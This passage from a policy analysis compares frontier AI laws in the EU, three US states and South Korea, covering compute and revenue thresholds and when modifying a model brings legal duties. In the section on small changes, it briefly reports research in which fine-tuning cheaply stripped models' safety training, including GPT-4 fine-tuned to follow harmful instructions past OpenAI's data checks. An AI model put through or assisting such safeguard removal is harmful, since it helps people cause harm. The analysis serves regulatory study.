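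An auditor under this act checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following the framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass, even if an outside expert would consider its model unsafe. The audit is still useful because it makes it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it.

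Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because frontier model developers will operate in these states as well as the rest of the country. So the strictest version of each duty matters most. Once New York's act takes effect, a developer that must report an incident there within 72 hours will gain little from California's 15-day deadline.

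### South Korea's single tier

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree sets the compute threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 operations or more. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that this is cumulative compute, which is also what the EU and American thresholds measure. Operators of these systems must manage risks and protect users throughout each system's life, and report these measures to the government.

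Exceeding the compute threshold may not be enough to bring a system under the rules. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice under the Act that combined the threshold with risk-based criteria. There is no revenue test, so a start-up and a large company with equally large models have the same duties. The Act also has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which depend on how people use a system. One system can fall under both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

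The fines are at most 30 million won, which is too little to worry a company that can train such a model. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A developer that complies probably does so to keep good relations with the government and stay in the Korean market.

### One model under five laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases one of the best models in the world, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and has never trained a larger one. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission, which presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. If it fails, it could be fined up to $60 million, or 3 percent of its revenue.

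In California the same company has no duties under Senate Bill 53, despite its revenue, because the model is below the 10^26 threshold. The New York and Illinois acts won't cover the model either, and it is below South Korea's threshold. Americans may still benefit from the tests done for the EU, since the company sells the same model in both places, but they have no right to see a summary of the results.

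The table changes the compute and revenue, and treats the New York and Illinois laws as already in force.

| Compute | Revenue | EU | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Systemic risk presumed | No duties | Below the figure |
| 6 × 10^25 | $300 million | Systemic risk presumed | No duties | Below the figure |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Systemic risk presumed | Large frontier developer | Above the figure |
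| 1.2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Systemic risk presumed | Frontier developer, no fines | Above the figure |
| 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | No duties | Below the figure |
| 5 × 10^22 | $2 billion | Probably not general-purpose, so no model duties | No duties | Below the figure |

Doubling the compute from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 changes nothing in the EU, but in three American states the company goes from having no duties to having the full set. Cutting its revenue to $300 million does not change its European duties, and the maximum fine falls only to €15 million. In the states, the lower revenue frees the company from the framework, the audit and all fines, even with the larger model.

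The company's duties also depend on the models it has already trained. If it had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations a year earlier, it would already be a large frontier developer and would have to publish and follow a framework. But the framework would have to cover only its frontier models. The company could still release the new model without the seven facts or a summary of its risks, even if the new model were much more capable.

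California's whistleblower rules protect employees who warn of catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, not only its frontier models. A safety researcher who warned the attorney general about the new model would therefore be protected. Illinois defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a similar warning there might not be protected.

### Breadth and weight

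The more a duty costs, the narrower its scope needs to be, because any wide threshold includes many models that pose little risk. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add 53 models, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. Suppose that a page of basic facts costs $20,000 to prepare and a full round of risk evaluations costs $2 million (both figures are invented). Extending the first duty to the extra models would cost about $1 million. Extending the second would cost $106 million, and much of that would be spent on old or mediocre models.

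This argument is sound but incomplete, because expensive duties are often the ones that prevent the most harm. Hardly anyone is worse off if a developer forgets to list the languages its model supports, but people could die if it never tests whether the model can help someone make a weapon. When a duty is expensive, an accurate threshold therefore matters even more than a narrow one. The 10^26 threshold is narrow, but it leaves out some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

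The trade-off between how widely a rule applies and how much it demands holds reasonably well within each law. The EU requires documentation from all providers of general-purpose models, but requires evaluations only for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Illinois requires audits only from companies that have both a very large model and high revenue. The broadest of these rules, also from the EU, requires almost anyone who offers a chatbot to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which takes very little effort.

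The burden of complying is what matters here, and it can be light even when a breach is very serious. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to companies of every size, but it places no burden on a company whose product can't make images. Providers of general image generators have a heavier burden because they need reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result.

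The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, yet its duties are heavier and it has no exemption for low revenue. This combination is easier to defend because a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the AI Office starts with discussions. Both reduce the burden of wrongly including a model, though a small developer still has to prepare its case.

California combines light duties with a narrow scope. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report likewise says Senate Bill 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. If evidence is the aim, the basic duties should cover more models. A developer that can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations can also afford to publish a web page,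 and reporting incidents would add little work because so few events qualify.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that a wide category blurs the distinction between frontier models and the much larger number of capable systems, and so makes exceptional rules less targeted. That is a good reason not to require audits at 10^25, but a weaker reason not to require publishing seven facts, which is hardly an exceptional rule.

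The laws' histories also show that legislators don't simply accept a narrower scope in return for heavier duties. Earlier Californian proposals included audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, and Senate Bill 53 has neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final act also omits the audits in earlier drafts. The amendments there narrowed the group of large developers too, so legislators reduced both the duties and the scope. Illinois is the best example of the trade-off, because its legislators kept the narrow scope they had borrowed and imposed a heavier duty within it.

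### Staying just below a cut-off

At a sharp cut-off, a company acquires a whole set of duties at once. For example, a hypothetical frontier developer with $500 million in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin might expect compliance to cost $5 million a year if it is classed as large. It would need another $25 million in revenue to earn back the $5 million, so it would be better off at exactly $500 million than anywhere between there and $525 million.

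Economists have studied this effect in French labour law, where many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, a pattern visible in the data without any model. The paper then used a model to estimate that the rules acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour. It put their cost to the country at 3.4 percent of GDP in the main version of the model, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely, so the total depends heavily on assumptions about wages.

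Some of those firms may have had more employees than they declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, found signs of such under-reporting. The same problem could arise with AI, where regulators mostly rely on the compute figures that developers report.

AI developers will probably not cluster just below the $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that doubles its sales every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, and it is unlikely to stop growing to avoid a safety framework. Compute is easier to adjust, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. A run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, uses about 10 percent less compute than a run of 1.05 × 10^26, just over it. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress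 that Ho and colleagues estimated, the developer could make up the difference in about three weeks.

Nobody has yet shown that developers are keeping models below the thresholds to avoid the duties, and with only a few dozen models near the thresholds, a cluster just below them would be hard to detect. Anthropic has urged California to lower its threshold, so the number of Anthropic models below 10^26 operations is probably not a sign that the company is trying to stay outside the law.

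### Graduated duties

Lawmakers can make avoidance less attractive by introducing duties in several smaller steps. Suppose the developer in the example paid $1 million for compliance at $500 million in revenue and another $1 million at each further $100 million, up to the full $5 million. With $520 million in revenue, it would save $1 million by shrinking back to $500 million but lose $4 million in profit. Under the single cut-off, it would have saved $5 million by shrinking and come out $1 million ahead.

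The EU added a step of this kind in 2026, although for company size rather than models. The Act already had easier rules for small and medium-sized firms, which a growing company lost as soon as it became too big. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended some of these rules to "small mid-cap" companies to smooth the transition. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in total assets. These companies get simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management and adjusted limits on fines. The first two mainly help makers of high-risk AI systems, so a developer of frontier models gains less from the change.

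Some obligations can rise gradually with a company's size. A fine of 3 percent of turnover grows in proportion to turnover once turnover exceeds €500 million. California's maximum fine, by contrast, is fixed at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that has just become large and 0.01 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. New York's large developers fund the regulator in proportionate shares, so a developer that has just joined the group doesn't owe the same fixed amount as the others.

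Lawmakers can also phase in a duty, as Illinois did by giving developers that have just become large at least 90 days before their first audit requirement. This works for organisational duties, since hiring an auditor or writing a framework takes months. A delay is a poor fit for testing a model before release, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid can do so from the day it is released.

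More steps also mean more thresholds for companies to track. A developer might have to check its compute against two figures and its revenue against five, under the laws of several states. The few companies near the frontier can afford lawyers to do this. Duties should therefore increase in the smallest steps at the top, where they cost the most, while one simple threshold is enough for a duty such as publishing seven facts.

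## When does building on someone else's model bring duties?

Most software companies build on a large model that another firm trained, and the original developer's duties don't automatically pass to them. But if a company changes the model enough, the law may treat that company as a developer too.

### From using a model to changing it

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a general-purpose model, from writing prompts up to distillation. The table adds merging and shows how each method is usually treated under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

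| Step | What the company does | Does it take on a model provider's duties in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the model | Sends requests to the supplier's servers and shows the answers | No |
| Settings and instructions | Adjusts how random the answers are, or attaches standing instructions to each request | No |
| Retrieval | Has its software look up documents and pass them to the model | No |
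| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on its own examples, which changes the weights | Only if the extra training is very large |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | Yes, if the smaller model is itself general-purpose |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | Unclear |

The office company has already taken the first three steps. None of them changes the weights, so in the EU the company is the provider of an AI system, and its supplier remains responsible for the model.

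A company can become a model's provider even without changing the model. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats that second company as the model's provider. The second company would then have to document a training run it had no part in. This is a particular risk with open models, since anyone can download one without reading the licence.

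Hacker and Holweg think that branding should also make a firm the provider of someone else's model. In their view, this applies to a firm that offers the model to its staff under its own name, as "PromptCompany-GPT", but not to one that uses a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". They argue by analogy with a rule about putting one's name on a high-risk system. The analogy is debatable, because lawmakers didn't extend that rule to general-purpose models, and the Commission's examples of model providers don't include a firm that only renames a model.

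Companies that use open models may also receive less information, because the Act exempts developers of open models without systemic risk from documentation duties. The exemption requires a genuinely free licence, and the Commission would refuse it to a developer that requires a separate licence above a certain number of users.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act's recitals mention that companies may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission proposed that anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

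Suppose the office company downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of business letters, or about 25 million letters of 400 tokens each. The formula C = 6ND gives:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10^24 operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10^21 operations

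The company would need 500 times more fine-tuning to reach the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the rule amounts to a comparison of tokens. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same letters takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for companies that modify large models.

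The Commission first proposed a much stricter threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* gives it as about 3 × 10^21 operations, which the fine-tuning on letters would have exceeded.

The final threshold is so high that even very ambitious modifications can fall below it. Erben and colleagues reported that about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went into training after the main run. If a different company had done that work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have used about a quarter as much compute as the original training, which is below the one-third threshold. Yet the company would have turned an ordinary language model into one of the best reasoning models of its time. The Commission could still argue that the capabilities had changed significantly, since the threshold is only indicative, but the company could not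 have known in advance whether it would.

The European Commission intended the rule to affect few companies. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking, because companies may use more compute to modify models in future.

A modifier that becomes a provider usually has limited duties. It must document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, although the Commission doesn't say so.

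### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses its own thresholds instead, taking a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Threshold if the compute is known | Threshold if it is unknown |
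|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 operations | 2.1 × 10^24 (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^22 (79 billion tokens) |
| 405 billion parameters, 3.8 × 10^25 operations | 1.3 × 10^25 (5.2 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 (1.4 trillion tokens) |

The office company's 10 billion tokens are well below all four thresholds. But for the smaller model, the threshold is 63 times lower when the modifier doesn't know the figure. A modifier therefore faces a stricter rule if its supplier keeps the figure secret, and it can do little except ask for it in the contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for providers and licensees to settle such matters by contract. The problem is smaller with open models, because anyone can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of training tokens.

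Companies can also fine-tune a model without holding its weights, by uploading examples that the supplier uses to train the model on its own servers. The Commission decides case by case who the modifier is in this arrangement. Control of the weights may be an important factor, which would suggest that the supplier is the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer guidance also considers who has operational control over the resulting system, which could suggest that the customer is.

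### Distilled and merged models

A company that distils a model trains a new one, so it is the new model's developer and the one-third rule doesn't apply. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens written by a 405-billion-parameter teacher takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations. That is below the EU's 10^23 threshold, so the new model is probably not general-purpose under the Commission's indicator. Generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 operations, but that compute counts only towards the threshold for systemic risk.

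Hacker and Holweg would close this gap by presuming that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the same generality and capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes how a developer might exploit the gap. It could train a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never offer it in the EU, and sell only the smaller distilled model there. Harned adds that this might not work because the Act also allows for benchmarks and other evidence of capability.

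Merging models is harder to classify. Suppose a company averages the weights of two open models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The averaging takes almost no compute, so under the one-third rule it looks like a trivial modification. But the Commission's instructions for counting compute require adding the totals of merged models, which gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines don't explain how to reconcile the two rules.

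Some combinations involve no training, so they add no training compute for a regulator to count. Harned describes researchers who linked six open models so that they could build on one another's answers. The combination beat GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, on a benchmark of responses to instructions.

### California's derivative models

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered some modified models. The final version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that it also treated a fine-tuned version of such a model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar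 amounts.

SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 30 percent of its main one, close to the EU's third. The important difference was in how the two treated modifications below the threshold. In the EU, someone who makes such a modification has no duties as a model provider, and the original provider has no explicit duty to control what the modifier does. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor derivatives below the threshold posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

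Developers of open models objected strongly to this. Once they publish a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer can't see this happening or take the model back. If developers might be liable for what strangers did with their models, their safest course would be to stop publishing weights, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that depend on them.

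The objection is right that the developer lacks control after release, but the developer does control the release itself and can test beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. It would still have been difficult to determine how much care was reasonable for a model that nobody can recall, and developers would have had to wait for a court to decide.

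Legislators dropped the duty for derivatives in Senate Bill 53. The law counts the compute for the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, and therefore has a frontier model.

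The result may change if two companies share the work. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. If one company did the main training run, an unrelated company did the reinforcement learning, and neither met the threshold alone, a literal reading would make neither a frontier developer, although the model would be the same. The definition has a sensible purpose, since without it a company that fine-tuned a frontier model on a few thousand letters might become a frontier developer.

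The EU's rules have a similar gap. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and the modification takes 2.5 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the modification uses less than a third of the original's compute. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's draft would have made the modifier a provider when the combined total first crossed the systemic-risk threshold. They welcomed this as a way to stop companies from splitting up development. The final guidelines have no such condition for modifiers.

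### New York's clause on distillation

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models. According to the National Law Review, the clause applied to using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The larger model had to be a frontier model and the compute for distillation had to cost more than $5 million, according to Alston & Bird.

The cost condition would have excluded most small companies. Clark estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that price, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, and the training run for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have cost less than $50,000.

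The March 2026 amendments removed the clause and the $100 million cost condition for frontier models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Legislators were aligning the act with California's. They seem to have dropped the clause mainly because California had no equivalent, so its removal isn't evidence that distilled models are safe.

Uniform definitions make it easier to comply in several states, but the clause was one of the few attempts in American law to cover models whose capabilities come from another model's training. The Center for Data Innovation points out that distillation and related methods, such as pruning (removing less important parts of a model), pass on much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model trained with 10^25 operations is now outside the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois,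 however closely it matches the model it was distilled from.

### Small changes with large effects

Compute is an especially poor guide to the risk of a modification. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed models' safety training while keeping most of their abilities. In one, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks on the training data didn't catch it. In another, researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on the office company's letters might therefore make its model more willing to help with something dangerous, without anyone intending it.

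Modifications can also add abilities. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or to choose the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1 percent is 6.3 × 10^22 operations, about 3 percent of the EU's threshold for modifiers. A fivefold increase in its training compute would bring the total to 3.2 × 10^25, well above the threshold for systemic risk. The comparison holds only for the tasks that a technique improves, so it doesn't mean that the modified model matches a larger one overall.

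Hacker and Holweg add that some risky changes involve no training. A company could instruct a model to produce hate speech, or connect it to an archive of documents about nuclear security.

These are strong reasons to doubt the one-third rule as a test of danger, but they are weaker evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would bring in thousands of harmless projects before it was low enough to cover the ways of removing safeguards that take the least compute.

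### Other ways to regulate modifiers

Governments could regulate modifiers directly, which would let them act against the company that made a dangerous change. But there are many modifiers. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Many of these customers would know too little about the underlying model to assess it properly.

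Governments could instead require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications. Developers could check who their customers are, watch for fine-tuning on data about weapons, or carry out extra checks before allowing fine-tuning that uses more than, for example, 10 percent of the original training compute. Developers already do some of this. But the approach is impractical for open models, and a cautious developer might forbid useful modifications along with dangerous ones. If the rule bound only the original firm, a developer might also avoid it by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

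Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties for original developers, while governments watch for harm from modified models. If that harm proves serious, they would add duties for a small group of modifiers. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks in dangerous fields, or the use of a lot of compute. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

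This test fits the evidence better than the one-third rule does. It would leave out the office company's letters but cover someone who removes a model's safeguards in an afternoon. But criminals won't register, so it would mainly affect companies that publish or sell modified models. It also depends on what the modifier knows, so a company that weakened the safeguards by accident and never tested them might be exempt. The voluntary guidance could help with this, because Williams and colleagues want original developers to provide or recommend tests that modifiers can run on the changed model.

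Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but add "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. Anyone who modifies a model would become a provider if the modification exceeded the threshold or the review found major new risks. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive and fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally bring no new duties, but fine-tuning on hate speech would.

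Their test is broad enough that a company would also count as a provider if it fine-tuned a model on news reports about named people, because the model might then invent accusations against them. That risk is real, but a provider's basic duties do little to reduce it. The review would also bring back some of the uncertainty that a numerical threshold avoids, since two companies could review the same change and reach different conclusions.

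Liability law can fill part of the gap. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that relies on an outdated manual, and a worker gets hurt. The model worked as intended, and the fault lies with the company that chose the manual. They argue that ordinary liability law should deal with such cases. They also argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model should count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. A company below every compute threshold could still have to pay for harm it causes.

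They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model for comparison. If the office company's fine-tuned model wrote a defamatory letter, the company could give the original model the same request several times. If the original never produced anything similar, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause.

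## What does an unclear scope do to developers of widely used software?

Suppose the office company also sells a customer-service program that online shops put on their websites to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. The program uses a language model licensed from another firm, and the company has never trained a large model itself. But thousands of shops use the program, so the company encounters AI rules in many countries and in many customers' contracts. When it can't tell whether a rule applies, it can pay for advice, comply just in case, leave the AI feature out of the product, or decide that the rule doesn't apply.

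### How uncertainty becomes a cost

The company's choice depends on how likely it thinks the rule is to apply, and on what it would lose by wrongly ignoring it. Suppose that compliance costs $50,000, that wrongly ignoring the rule would cost $400,000, and that the company sees a 20 percent chance that the rule applies. (All these figures are invented.)

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Comply just in case | $50,000 |
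| Ignore the rule | 20% of $400,000 = $80,000 |
| Pay $15,000 for advice that settles the question | $15,000 + 20% of $50,000 = $25,000 |
| Pay $15,000 for advice that doesn't settle it, then comply | $65,000 |
| Leave the feature out | The profit it would have earned |

If the rule contains a clear definition, a lawyer can usually tell the company whether it applies. If the rule covers "advanced AI systems" and nobody has defined "advanced", the lawyer can only say that it probably doesn't apply. The cheapest way to keep the feature is then to comply, even though the company thinks there is an 80% chance that it doesn't have to. If the feature would earn only $40,000, the company is better off leaving it out.

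If enforcement is weak and wrongly ignoring the rule would cost only $100,000, the expected cost of ignoring it falls to $20,000, and the company ignores it instead. The same vague wording can therefore lead one firm to do needless work and another to do nothing. The needless work hurts small firms most, because they pay about as much for legal advice as large firms do.

The Institute for Law and AI describes both reactions in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, and also warns of higher enforcement costs. Its example is a lawsuit over the word "small". An American energy law covered "small electric motors" without making clear how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the Department of Energy set the upper limit at 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small, and lost the following year. A dispute about "advanced" would be harder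 to resolve, because there is no agreed unit for AI like horsepower for motors.

### How voluntary principles become binding

No regulator fines a company for misreading a voluntary code, but the company could still face legal or financial consequences. A shop's purchasing department could add a clause to its standard contract requiring suppliers to follow the G7 code for advanced AI systems "where applicable". A supplier that breached the code would then breach the contract, and a judge might have to decide what "applicable" means. A city council could require the same promise from bidders, leaving a small supplier little room to negotiate. An insurer could ask about the code on an application form and later dispute a claim because the answer was wrong.

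Companies worry about the consequences of failing to comply with AI rules. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey on the EU AI Act in which 53 percent of respondents named contractual or commercial consequences among their main concerns about non-compliance, and 80 percent named legal and liability risks. However, the survey had only 15 respondents, and the questions concerned a law rather than governance principles.

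A number can also influence companies without being a legal requirement. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the comparison group's. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes this as a rule of thumb, and the city's law doesn't mention it or require employers to meet it. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in employers' published audits were below 0.8. Perhaps employers chose software that met the figure, or perhaps those with worse results kept them private. Either way, they seem to have been reacting to the four-fifths rule.

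Lawmakers also borrow from earlier texts. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes the OECD's voluntary principles and a UNESCO recommendation as the normative foundation of the EU Act's approach. The 10^26 threshold, now in three state laws, began in President Biden's executive order as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses it too. A software company that dismisses a definition because it is voluntary or temporary may therefore later find it in a law.

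### One product under two definitions

A shop might ask the maker of the customer-service program whether it follows the G7 code for "advanced AI systems". Because the term is undefined, the maker could justify either answer, as with the word processor.

The answer might also change without any decision by the company, for example if its supplier upgraded the model. The company might send easy questions to a small, old model and hard ones to a new model, so that the program was "advanced" only for some customers. If a competitor has already said yes, the company's sales staff will want to say yes too. The company might then produce a risk report with a section on biological weapons copied from its supplier's documents, which would make nobody safer.

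Under Senate Bill 53, the company only needs to know whether it has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. It hasn't, so it has no duties under the act. It doesn't need its supplier's compute figure, because the duties fall on whoever trained the model, and it would still have no duties if the supplier changed the model.

In the EU, the company has no duties as a model provider unless it modifies the model very heavily, but it has some duties for the program. Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), a statement by the German digital industry's association, lists the rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. The company must tell users that the chatbot is AI. It must also mark the chatbot's output in machine-readable form, with a transition period until December 2026 for systems already in use.

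The program is harder to classify if it also distributes customers' questions among a shop's human staff. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) considers a call-centre worker to whom AI assigns requests. Under the draft Act, a system that allocated tasks to workers could be high-risk. The researchers thought the classification might depend on what the employer had told its staff, and on whether they would face consequences for not following the system. The software company's duties could therefore depend on how each shop manages its employees.

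### How often companies can't classify their systems

The call-centre example comes from a study of 106 AI systems used in ordinary business functions such as marketing, purchasing and accounting. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in industry, took the systems from a public library of examples. It worked with partner companies to turn the draft Act into four questions: whether a system was AI, whether the Act applied to it, whether the Act prohibited it, and whether it was high-risk.

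The researchers classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. They couldn't clearly classify the other 42, which were 40 percent of the total. These included four of the 14 customer-service systems and seven of the ten in accounting and finance. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18 to 58 percent, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent.

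The 40 percent figure probably overstates the uncertainty that companies face today. The researchers worked from short descriptions of systems, which they said made some cases unclear, and a company would know more about a system it had built. They also reported, after discussions with European institutions, that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. Legislators then changed the draft before passing it. The study also provides little evidence about cost, because appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk category rather than observing what they did.

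Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested the final Act on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified their own AI projects while researchers watched, and 67 used an online questionnaire alone. Some of the eleven had trouble with the term "AI system" and with "direct interaction with natural persons", which helps decide whether the chatbot rule applies. The customer-service program clearly interacts with people, but a version that drafts replies for an employee to send would be harder to classify.

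Only 21 of the 67 people who worked alone reported difficulty with particular questions, which suggests that examples and explanations can make a complicated rule usable. But the researchers studied how people used the questionnaire, not whether their classifications were correct, so some people who were confident may have been wrong.

A small company might instead try a free online compliance checker. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of them, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. They ran six test cases, including an online shop's chatbot, through eight of the checkers. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in the reports contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13 to 23 percent in collections of scientific writing. Only four of the eight checkers identified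 the user's role, such as provider or deployer.

Some of this caution is justified, since the answer can depend on facts that the checker doesn't have. But another checker, based on a chatbot, classified the same system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. A company would be unwise to cancel or release a product based on those classifications.

Business surveys also report widespread confusion, although their sponsors often have an interest in the answer. Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* reports that 68 percent of European businesses in a 2025 survey for its cloud business struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. They planned to invest 28 percent less in AI over the next year than businesses that understood the rules. The confusion may have reduced their investment, but businesses with little interest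 in AI also have less reason to study the law. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI*, about the following year's survey of 17,000 businesses, reports the cost of compliance in general, so it doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

Arthur Cox's *Navigating the EU AI Act*, which bears more directly on scope, found that 25 percent of respondents were unsure whether they were providers or deployers. Arthur Cox is an Irish law firm that sells advice on such matters. The respondents were responsible for decisions about AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025), so they should have been better informed than most.

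Legal uncertainty isn't always a company's main problem. In *Digitalisierung im Fadenkreuz* (2026), a survey of nearly 5,000 companies by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), 58 percent named a lack of time as a barrier to going digital, while nearly a third named legal uncertainty. In *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), ten of the eleven people interviewed either didn't know the Act or had done nothing specific to comply with it. Companies that haven't read an unclear rule don't spend money working out what it means, at least until someone enforces it.

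### Employers who decided for themselves

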